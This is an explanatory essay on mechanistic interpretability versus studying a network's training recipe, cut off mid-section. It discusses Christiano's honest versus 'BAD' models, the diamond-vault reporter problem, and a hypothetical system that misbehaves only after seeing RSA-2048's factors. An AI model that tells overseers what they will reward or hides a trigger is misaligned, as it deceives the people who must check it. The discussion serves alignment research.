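# Understanding What a Trained Neural Network Has Learned, Not Only How It Was Trained

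## Two ways to describe a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an input such as a photograph or text as a list of numbers, passes it through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons, and produces a label, a prediction or the next word. Developers write and run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, rather than picking them by hand. The resulting network may translate well or play strong Go, but its developers still cannot say how it arrives at a word or a move.

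Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network has learned by examining the network itself. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to knowing the training procedure and testing the outputs. The question has some urgency in AI safety, where developers want to know whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its makers intended. Without interpretability, they can only observe the model's behaviour, and a deceptive model would also behave well.

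### Training as search

The training recipe is everything the developer specifies: the architecture, data, objective, optimiser and settings. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe this recipe for the standard case, in which every training example comes with its right answer. The architecture fixes the number of neurons and their connections but not the weights, so it defines a set of possible networks, one for each choice of weights. The objective, or loss function, expresses the gap between the network's output and the right answer as a number. Training searches the set for a network whose average loss over the data is low.

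Trying every setting is hopeless even for small networks, so developers use gradient descent. It starts from random weights. For each weight the computer works out the slope of the loss, i.e. how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is the value of weight $i$ after $n$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. For example, suppose a network has a single weight and outputs $w \times x$, and its one training example has input 2 and right answer 6. If $w$ starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error at that point is −16, so with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. More steps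 bring $w$ close to 3.

In a large network, the same update changes billions of weights at once. Stein and Raidl point out that the slope for each weight then depends on the current values of all the others. Nobody assigns any weight a job beforehand. When training ends, the developers test the network on examples they held back, and if it does badly, they change the settings and start again.

Training is a form of search, in that it tries candidates and keeps what scores well. Design is the more familiar way to make things, in which the maker puts together parts they understand. Someone who writes a sorting program can explain the reason for every line. The only reason for a gradient step is that it lowers the loss, and nothing in ordinary training favours weights that a person could understand. Many systems combine design and training. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, plays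 using a tree search that people wrote, guided by a trained network.

### The recipe and the computation

A trained network can be described by the code that defines it or by the weights it has after training. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast the length of the two: fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Developers understand the code and teach it to students. They can also inspect every weight and compute any internal value, so the usual phrase "black box" is a bit misleading. Even so, Lillicrap and Kording write that nobody they know feels they grasp how the processing works.

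A developer who has the recipe can make another network of the same kind, adapt the method to a new task, or ask what the data contained and left out. Lillicrap and Kording think the recipe is more useful than the architecture and weights to anyone who wants to alter a system. They argue that the architecture and weights alone are not much use outside the exact task the network already does. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, a 2020 review, discusses the proposal to describe a network by its architecture, objective and learning algorithm, and to treat its specific computations as emerging from those. It concedes that the main thing known about good weights is that optimisation can find them.

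The recipe leaves open how this network turns this photograph into this label. A trained network's learned cognition is the set of representations and computations it uses to turn inputs into outputs (the term does not imply that the network is conscious). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of the hide than by the shape, and models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A developer could know such a fish classifier's full recipe and its high test score without knowing that it relies on fingers. Test photographs from the same source also contain fingers, so the classifier does well on them, but it would have trouble with a photograph of a fish in a river.

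Someone who had looked through the training photographs might have suspected this, and could have checked by cropping out the hands, without examining the network's internals. Since that check requires already having the suspicion, examining the computation directly is most attractive when nobody knows what to test for.

Knowing the complete training recipe is also not enough to predict how training will go. Stein and Raidl distinguish between not knowing what the finished function encodes and not knowing how the learning process works, and they argue that developers face both problems. In one of their examples, an image classification network failed to converge under one rule for drawing its random starting weights but converged under another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, borrows a phrase from Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher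 there, who says these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the conditions for training but not the exact structure that results.

### A network that predicts planets

A thought experiment by the alignment researcher Alex Flint shows the difference between the two descriptions. Imagine a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Astronomers there record the positions of the planets over a few hundred days and train a network on them, and the network predicts positions accurately many days ahead. That is enough if they only want to predict positions, but they may also want to know why the planets move as they do. They know every detail of the training procedure, but it contains no law of gravity, and they cannot find one by reading the network's weights, of which there are perhaps billions.

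Flint presumes that the network has in some sense discovered Newton's laws, because they are the most compact way to predict positions far into the future. That seems to be the weakest point of the story, and researchers have since trained real networks on orbits to see what they learn. More than one computation can fit a few hundred days of positions. One network might work out each planet's acceleration from a pull that weakens with the square of the distance. Another might store a separate sum of repeating curves for each planet, as ancient astronomers did with epicycles. Their outputs could agree for the recorded days and for a good while afterwards. But if both were given the first few positions of a new comet, their predictions would differ, because the stored curves describe only the planets. The training recipe and past predictions would be the same for both networks, so to tell which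 one they had, the astronomers would have to examine its computation or wait for a comet to test it on.

They might also try to train the network to state the law in words, but nobody in that world could tell whether its answers were right. The law is therefore an example of what the alignment theorist Paul Christiano calls inaccessible information, which a model has learned but nobody can train it to report reliably.

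### What researchers look for inside

The planet predictor contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Once training has ended, the weights are the same for every input. The activations are the values that the neurons take for a particular input, so they change with the input. A claim about learned cognition that is based on examining the weights or the activations is a reading.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that a network represents, such as a curve at some spot in an image or the fact that a sentence is about music. The field has not settled on a more precise definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, consider three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a mixture of "cat" and "car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model that predicts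 protein structure may use chemistry that no human has a concept for yet. They use the third, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, but admit that it is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, prefer to define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors.

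Networks often represent a feature as a direction. The activations of a layer with $n$ neurons form a point in $n$-dimensional space, and the more strongly the feature is present, the further the point lies in that direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

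A circuit is a group of connected features or neurons that carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei describes one that Anthropic found in a language model. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

To find out whether a network represents some property, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input. For the planet predictor, they could record the activations on a few thousand nights, label each night by whether Mars was nearer to the Sun than usual, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also works on new nights, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. The probe may have picked up Mars's speed instead of its distance, since Mars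 moves faster when it is nearer to the Sun, or it may have found a by-product that the later layers ignore. Sharkey and colleagues list this reliance on correlations among the field's open problems.

An intervention tests whether the network uses a value that a probe has found. The researcher runs the network on an input, changes one internal value, lets the remaining layers finish, and compares the output with that of an untouched run. Everything else is identical in the two runs, so any difference in the output comes from the change. If raising the supposed "distance" value makes the predicted Mars slow down by about the right amount, the network was using that value as a distance, or as something that plays the same part. If the output doesn't change, the probe had probably found a value that tracks distance but that the network doesn't use for its prediction. Anthropic's best-known intervention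 amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Interventions can mislead too. A large intervention may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour in that state may not be good evidence of how it normally works. Changing activations along one direction may also change several features at once.

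### Superposition

The reason is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues named this superposition and demonstrated it in very small networks. Their model compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer neurons, $h = Wx$, and then estimates the original list from them, $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The term $b$ contains an adjustable constant for each feature, and these constants are all zero in what follows.

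Two neurons span a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles. To represent three features, we can place their directions at 120 degrees to one another, pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. We can then read out a feature by measuring how far the activations lie along its direction.

| Features present | Values of the two neurons | Read-out for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
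|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the other two show up as smaller negative values. ReLU removes this interference, so the recovery is perfect. Two features at once come out at half strength, and three cancel completely. How well the triangle works therefore depends on how often features coincide. Suppose each is present 5% of the time, independently of the others. The triangle's average squared error is then about 0.004. Giving two features a neuron each and using a constant best guess for the third produces an error of about 0.048, some twelve times as much. If each feature is present half the time, the triangle does worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.25. The two schemes have equal error when each feature is present a third of the time.

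Elhage and colleagues observed this trade in networks they trained. One network had two neurons to store five features of unequal importance. When features were common, it stored the two most important in directions at right angles to each other and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

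This makes a network harder to read. The first neuron in the triangle changes its value for all three features, and a value of zero can mean that none of them is present or that all of them are. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic; Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of their toy result would carry over to real networks. Researchers are still studying the toy model, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes networks that store some features in overlapping directions and leave out others from networks that store them all.

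### Partial and full understanding

A researcher may know what several parts of a network do and still be unable to explain how well the whole performs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that works on alignment theory, has a collection of tiny networks called *AlgZoo*, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. One of them, with 432 parameters, finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten and gets it right 95.3% of the time. ARC's researchers worked out approximately what five of its sixteen hidden neurons do. One, for instance, tracks the largest of the numbers that came before the latest one. This partial understanding explains some of the network's behaviour, but nobody has managed to derive the 95.3% accuracy from it.

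For ARC, a full understanding has to account for all of a network's performance. The explanation must estimate the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on samples. A huge list of separately checked cases would achieve that without explaining much, so ARC also counts the coincidences that an explanation assumes or leaves unexplained. An explanation is full when this count, in bits, is as small as the number of bits of selection that training used to pick out the network. ARC thinks it has roughly achieved this for a network with 32 parameters, but says it has not for the one with 432.

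Sharkey and colleagues use a less demanding definition. To them, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Partial understanding can be enough for a practical goal. A developer who learns that a fish classifier relies on fingers can fix the data, whatever else the network is doing. Partial understanding is much less helpful to a developer who needs to know that a network will never do a certain thing, because the eleven neurons that nobody has explained could produce an exception.

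## The arguments for studying the result and for studying the recipe

A developer who wants to learn about a trained model could train it to answer questions truthfully instead of studying its internals. In 2020 Christiano argued that this plan fails for questions whose answers nobody can check, however capable the model is. Flint concluded from this argument that people have to understand how such systems work internally. Lillicrap and Kording had argued in 2019 that researchers would do better to focus on the training recipe, which they considered the only thing about neural networks that anyone understands.

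### Questions that nobody can check

Christiano's example is a model that predicts what a woman named Alice will say next. Its developer can train it by comparing its predictions with what she actually says. To predict well, the model may form a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking. The developer would also like to ask the model about her thoughts, but has nothing to check its answers against.

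In Christiano's definition, information is accessible if people can get it by checking or by transfer. They can check a claim if they can test it against other accessible information at least once during training. Transfer happens when the simplest model that answers the checkable questions correctly also answers some further question correctly. For example, a model trained to predict the next day may also be good at predicting the next month, especially if it works by simulating the physics. Information is inaccessible if people can't reach it by repeating these two steps. The amount of money a bank customer really has may be inaccessible even though what the bank statement says is accessible.

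Christiano himself calls transfer dicey. One reader objected that a model could just as well transfer to false answers, and Christiano replied that a fact counts as accessible only if the model transfers to the right answer. That fixes the definition, but a developer looking at the model's answer to a new question still can't tell whether the model has transferred to right answers or false ones.

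He then compares three models:

- M predicts what Alice will say and answers other checkable questions.
- M* contains everything in M, plus extra machinery that turns M's representation of Alice's thoughts into a truthful description in words.
- BAD also contains everything in M, but for each question it works out which answer will get the lowest loss from the people training it, and gives that answer.

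Training can easily move a model away from M, which produces nothing sensible about Alice's thoughts. The difficulty is in getting M* and not BAD:

1. Developers have to compute the loss from what they can check, perhaps with a bonus for answers that sound plausible and fit together.
2. The loss that an answer will get is therefore accessible too, so a capable enough M can predict it.
3. BAD chooses its answers using that prediction, so its loss is at least as low as that of M*.
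4. A low loss is therefore no evidence that training has produced M* and not BAD.

A simple case shows the size of the problem. Let $t_i$ be the true answer to training question $i$ and $b_i$ the answer that the trainer believes and marks as correct. Over $n$ questions, the error rates are

$$E(M^*) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[t_i \neq b_i], \qquad E(\mathrm{BAD}) = 0$$

where $\mathbf{1}[t_i \neq b_i]$ is 1 if the trainer is wrong about question $i$ and 0 otherwise. If the trainer makes no mistakes, both models have an error rate of zero. If the trainer is wrong about 100 questions out of 10,000, M* has an error rate of 1% and BAD still has none, so training favours BAD. The two models also differ on questions outside the training set that would fool the trainer, but nobody has correct labels for those.

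The second premise fails for weak models, because a model that understands little about its trainers predicts their reactions badly, and BAD then does worse than M*. Christiano expects BAD to catch up by the time models reach human level. He considers training a model to be honest while it is still weak and hoping the honesty lasts, but finds such approaches brittle.

BAD also seems to do unnecessary computation, because it works out what is true and then what to say, whereas an honest model could report the truth directly. If training favoured models that compute less, it might produce M*. Christiano objects that BAD may still have the shorter description, since it only swaps one question for another, while M* needs machinery for translating M's representations into words. He adds that a preference for simple models seems to be important to how well machine learning works, so developers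 who replaced it with a preference for less computation might end up with less capable models. Another reader pointed out that an honest model also has to select which true things to mention, how precisely, and with what caveats. That involves working out what the trainer wants to know, so M* may not need much less computation than BAD.

Christiano argues that an AI system that used inaccessible facts would outcompete people who had to do without them. To show what doing without them would be like, he imagines a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves some easily measured number. The company would sacrifice whatever it couldn't measure, so its code would become unmaintainable and its customers would lose patience with it. He also notes that people need one particular quantity to be accessible, namely how well things are really going, while a dangerous system could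 pursue any accessible long-term goal.

If all this is right, a model's answers can't show whether it is M* or BAD. Christiano thought that even a crude understanding of the model's computation might be enough to tell them apart, though in 2020 he knew of no concrete proposal for how to get that understanding. He also listed changes to training, such as requiring two models that can't communicate to agree on a story, in the hope that the truth is the easiest thing to agree on. So the argument is mainly against relying on outputs. It supports studying a network's computation to the extent that such changes to the recipe don't work.

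### A diamond in a vault

One objection to the Alice example is that there may be no single fact about what she is thinking for a model to report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) restates the problem with a question that has a clear answer. In its example, an AI system protects a diamond by operating the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The system's predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

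Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. The predictor can only predict the footage correctly if it represents the tampering somewhere in its computation. The developers therefore attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal values to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train the reporter on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in the complicated ones.

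Two reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. For example, if the predictor has a variable for what is at each position in space, the translator checks the positions until it finds the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. The two reporters, which correspond to M* and BAD, disagree when a sequence of actions would fool a person.

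Christiano and colleagues don't know which of the two gradient descent would find. They want a training method that works in the worst case, so they play a game where a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible situation in which it fails. One such situation is enough to reject the method. Their counterexamples are therefore evidence of what could happen, but little evidence of how often real training would go wrong.

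Better labels are an obvious thing for the builder to try. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. A human operator exploits one and then labels the footage correctly, while a human observer checks three others and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer now gets a higher loss. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all one hundred gets the label right, and it will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

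The builder can also change what training favours among reporters with equal loss:

| Penalty on the reporter | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation gets more complicated as the predictor grows, but the model of human reasoning stays the same size |
| Computation time | The translator can look up results that the predictor has already worked out | If the training cases are not hard enough for a person's reasoning, imitating it may cost less than searching a huge predictor |
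| Use of values that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the footage | What people will believe may be settled before what is true |

The penalty on computation time is a more exact version of the point about BAD's extra work, and Christiano and colleagues consider it relatively hopeful. They cannot rule out that someone will find training cases hard enough to make the direct translator clearly faster. But their example for the last row of the table suggests why this is difficult. A skilled robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter under pressure to answer early can save time by giving the answer that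 people will believe.

All three penalties are changes to the recipe, so a developer could in principle use them without looking inside the network. But whether they work depends on facts about the predictor's learned cognition: how large its internal model is, how different that model is from a person's, and in what order it computes things. A developer who knows only the recipe can't tell whether a penalty has produced the translator or the simulator.

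In 2021 the three authors were optimistic about making significant progress within a year. ARC has since turned mostly to estimating a model's behaviour from its weights. It has mostly set aside a related idea, detecting when a particular output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to a researcher at ARC, nobody has turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

### Trusting a machine by its parts

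*Search versus design* (Flint, 2020) starts from how people come to trust complicated machines. When the American aviation regulator approves a new aircraft, it looks at test results, but it also requires the manufacturer to describe how each subsystem works. Flint thinks tests alone are enough only for simple artifacts. For complicated ones, we need to be able to break them into pieces we understand. Search doesn't produce such pieces, or at least nothing about it favors them, so Flint concludes that we have no good way to establish trust in what it produces.

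Flint's example is a neural network that sorts lists of whole numbers, in a setting where a single mistake would kill many people. Sorting suits machine learning about as well as any task can, because the developer can generate unlimited examples with correct answers and knows exactly which inputs are possible. Even so, Flint would not deploy the network on the basis of its test results alone. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten numbers between 1 and 100, and testing them all at a million per second would take over three million years. Even then, longer lists and larger numbers would be untested. Instead, he would go through the layers, write down in code what each piece seems to do, and check whether the pieces together form a correct sorting algorithm.

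A theorem from computer science shows how much knowing a device's structure can help in testing it. The theorem applies to devices that sort using only a fixed series of steps, each comparing two positions and swapping their contents if they are in the wrong order. If such a device correctly sorts every list of zeros and ones, it correctly sorts every list of numbers, so 1,024 tests are enough for lists of ten. But a tester can rely on the theorem only after establishing that the device consists of such steps, and a trained network normally doesn't consist of them.

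However, people can use the sorting network safely without understanding it. A few lines of code can check whether each output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, and if the check fails, an ordinary sorting program can sort the input instead. This works because a sorted list is accessible in Christiano's sense. Flint's first premise is therefore too strong as a general rule. It holds where people can't check an output or where a mistake does damage before anyone can react, which are also the cases that worry Christiano.

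The second premise concerns what makes a part understandable. Flint calls an account of an artifact a helpful story if it is simple, and accurate enough that people who rely on it come to no harm. An artifact together with its helpful story is an abstraction layer. For example, a programmer can use a database by thinking of rows and tables, without knowing where the data is stored in memory. Engineers build a little, rearrange the result into parts with helpful stories, and then build on those parts. Flint calls the building construction and the rearranging factorization, and search does only construction. He compares a trained network to a program picked from all the programs that do the job, most of which are tangled.

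A simple explanation of a network can be inaccurate. Flint discusses work by Mike Wu and colleagues, who trained networks for medical diagnosis so that a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, would approximate their outputs. On one task the tree and the network agreed on 85–90% of test cases. The tree doesn't explain the network's outputs in the remaining cases, and it doesn't show how the network arrives at any of its outputs.

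Flint's view of search is probably too bleak, and he mentions some of the evidence against it. Natural selection is a search, yet trees and human bodies have organs with recognisable functions. By the time he wrote, Olah's team had found parts of image networks that combine eyes, snout and fur into a dog's head. Flint finds this exciting, but he notes that it took years of work on networks with a simple task and no memory, and he expects more sophisticated systems to be much harder to understand. He therefore proposes that researchers automate design, so that computers produce artifacts together with helpful stories about them, and design can benefit from growing computing power as search does.

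When Flint made an earlier version of his argument, Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that there was no record of competitive designs to imitate. Flint had pointed to aeroplanes, microwaves and ballpoint pens as things that people design successfully. Christiano agreed that these were a good sign, but said they don't show how to design a system that understands speech. His main hope for design was that AI systems might become the designers, which would let design use large amounts of computing power too. He thought it was completely unclear whether that would be enough to beat search, and he preferred to prepare for a future in which developers keep using search. The language models that came to dominate the field after 2020 are products of search.

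Another reader asked what happens when a carefully designed system reads a book. Its makers did not design what it learns from the book. Flint accepted that a well-designed system would probably still use search internally to make sense of its data. Design could make the learning process understandable, but people would still have to find out what the system had learned.

### The case for the recipe

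Lillicrap and Kording have a different reason for doubting that people will understand trained networks. They think understanding requires a description short enough for a person to grasp and communicate. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go, despite a long history of instructional books. Any small set leaves out a lot of information about how to play better.

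Lillicrap and Kording expect most useful networks to be more like Go. Recognising objects requires many facts that don't follow from one another, for example that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. A network that has learned such facts must store them somewhere. They report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 free parameters, and that people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They therefore recommend studying the recipe, which fits on a few pages, and likewise advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

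Blake Richards and 31 co-authors, including Lillicrap and Kording, published a similar argument about the brain that year. Zenke Lab's *Perspective* (2019), a summary from one co-author's group, lists network architecture, objective functions and learning rules as the elements to focus on. This may well be good advice for neuroscience, where nobody yet knows the brain's learning rules and finding them would be a major discovery. The developers of a neural network already know its learning rule because they wrote it. They can still discover a lot about how the recipe affects the result, but they won't learn anything new about a particular trained network by rereading its recipe.

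The recipe is also less compact than it looks. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* points out that it includes the training data, and asks whether a description of how vision works must always include all of ImageNet. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody could take in all those images, but think we understand the rule that turns the data into a network and can leave the data to the computer. But then our understanding leaves out facts the network learned from the data, such as the connection between fish and fingers.

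Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about complete descriptions that could perform the task, and a developer with a practical goal often needs much less. They accept that simplified accounts can be useful for prediction, and compare them to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure. But they doubt that the comparison holds well for brains, because brain cells, unlike the atoms of a gas, are not interchangeable. They also accept that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet, or prove that doing so is impossible. Their advice to study the recipe, given in 2019, was explicitly advice for that time.

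### AlphaZero's short description

AlphaZero is the strongest example for studying the recipe, because it learned by playing against itself, without training data. A researcher at ARC observes that a short program and a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, are in principle enough to specify AlphaZero. The program contains the rules of the games and the learning algorithm. Anyone who runs it with the same seed will get the same weights, if we ignore small differences in how computers round numbers. In this sense the weights contain no information that isn't already in the recipe.

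Yet someone who has read the program can't say what move AlphaZero will make in a given position. They would have to run the whole of training and then give the position to the finished network. Similarly, a few lines of code define π completely, but a computer has to run them to find out whether its trillionth digit is even. Running AlphaZero's program also gives the answer for only one position at a time. To learn whether AlphaZero ever misjudges a certain kind of endgame, someone would have to train the network and then test or examine it.

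So a description can be complete and still be of little use, because getting anything out of it takes too much computation. The ARC researcher suggests looking for a series of descriptions between the two extremes. It would start with the short program that takes very long to run, and each later program would produce the same network with more lines and in less time. Each extra line would have to save computation by supplying a fact about the network that the shorter program had to compute. The series might be a precise way to describe the network's structure. The researcher calls these thoughts half-baked and says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

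The same researcher also gives a reason why people who study the result may need the recipe. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble any program so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were that scrambled, examining them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. This argument concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that ordinary networks are nearly that hard to read. But it makes the training run a third thing to study, alongside the recipe and the finished weights.

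### Understanding as a filter

Daniel Filan, another alignment researcher, has a more modest use for understanding and no plan for building an aligned system. He wants developers to be able to examine a system they have already built, find out whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try to, and prevent its use if the answer is bad. He assumes that developers would do this if it were easy, since a catastrophe would harm them too.

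The examination has to happen before the system acts in the world, and Filan doesn't think tests can replace it. It is hard to simulate every situation that the head of a company like Amazon might face, and other people may change their behaviour in response to the system or try to exploit it. He also gives the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge, which nobody had split into its two prime factors. A system might behave well until it sees those factors and badly afterwards. No developer could include them in a test, but the system might well encounter them years later.

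A filter of this kind needs a definition of what to look for. Some philosophers and computer scientists call a system an agent if people can best predict it by assuming it pursues a goal. Filan considers this definition useless for his purpose because it depends on the observer and on having watched the system run. He wants definitions based on facts available before the system runs, such as its weights, and admits that nobody has a satisfactory one for "belief" or "optimisation".

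A critic of Filan's proposal thought it would be prohibitively expensive. Olah's team had spent years on a single image classifier, so human effort made up over 99% of the cost of a network that people understood. Even if researchers learned to divide networks into neat modules, so that the effort grew only in proportion to size, an understood system might cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary one. Engineers build laptops to be understandable, but the critic couldn't explain one at the level of detail the proposal required, despite a lot of training in computer science. The critic thought regulation or a growing set of standard safety tests was more likely to prevent a catastrophe. Filan replied that only the developers need to understand the system, and that nobody knew how hard this was because so few people had tried.

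The critic's figures are for a thorough understanding, but a filter can be useful with much less. Suppose that one in a hundred new models is dangerous, and that a reading that takes little work flags 80% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, it flags 80 of the 100 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones. About one in 470 of the models that pass is dangerous, down from one in a hundred. Twenty dangerous models still get through, which is far too many if one is enough to cause a catastrophe. The improvement also depends on developers using the reading only to reject models. If they train the next model to pass it, it may no longer catch 80% of the dangerous ones.

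## Does the training recipe determine what is learned?

If we ignore rounding, a recipe and its random seed together determine every weight in a network, as the AlphaZero example showed. This rarely helps, because developers pick seeds arbitrarily and don't know what a given seed will produce. The recipe alone allows a range of networks, and it takes experiments to find out how much their computations differ. Networks from a single recipe can get almost identical test scores and still follow different rules, though developers often assume that such differences don't matter as long as all the networks pass the same tests.

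### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of labelled examples. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

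On the ordinary test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and 526 of the 9,815 questions were answered incorrectly by all 100. McCoy and colleagues then tried sentence pairs that use the same words but change who does what. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. Guessing would get half of these pairs right.

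| Sentence pair | Does it follow? | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | No | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 4% | 1% |
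| The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 99% | 100% | 100% |

All the copies answered "yes" to passive sentences nearly every time. On simple swaps of subject and object, the results depended heavily on the seed. None of the copies had really learned the grammar, since even the one that did best on swaps must have failed on at least 96% of the misleading passives. The recipe therefore determined only part of what BERT learned about sentence structure, and the rest depended on chance.

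Other researchers looked for this difference in the weights. If each setting of the weights is a point in a landscape and the loss is the height at that point, two networks lie in the same basin when a path connects them without crossing a ridge of high loss. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues sorted the 100 copies by basin and got essentially the same two groups as when they sorted them by their scores on the misleading sentences. The weights therefore contained information that the ordinary test didn't reveal. But the basins alone don't show which group relies on shared words, so someone still had to test the networks on the altered sentences to find out.

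D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, described the general problem. If $R_P(f)$ is the average loss of a predictor $f$ on new data from the same source as the training data, the near-optimal predictors in the set $\mathcal{F}$ that the architecture allows are

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \approx \min_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) \,\}$$

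A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different members of $\mathcal{F}^*$, much as the equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions. This is a problem when the members behave differently on data from other sources, because the usual test doesn't detect those differences.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. One network for diagnosing skin lesions came to rely on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink does help to predict cancer in those photographs, the best predictors for them will use it whatever the random seed, and the developers need different data. When the recipe is underspecified, a predictor that uses the right features would score just as well as one that doesn't. Another training run might produce such a predictor, but the developers couldn't tell from the test score.

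D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by changing arbitrary choices, such as the seed, and giving the resulting models stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. They tested models for image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records, and found evidence of underspecification in all four. They recommend that developers test explicitly for every behaviour an application needs. McCoy and colleagues' result also supports better behavioural testing, since they exposed the difference between the copies without examining any neurons.

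### Language models trained from scratch

The copies of BERT shared nearly all their starting weights, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would vary even more if researchers repeated the pretraining too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 complete pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. The seed set the starting weights and the order of the text.

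Models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy, but they often chose different answers. van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

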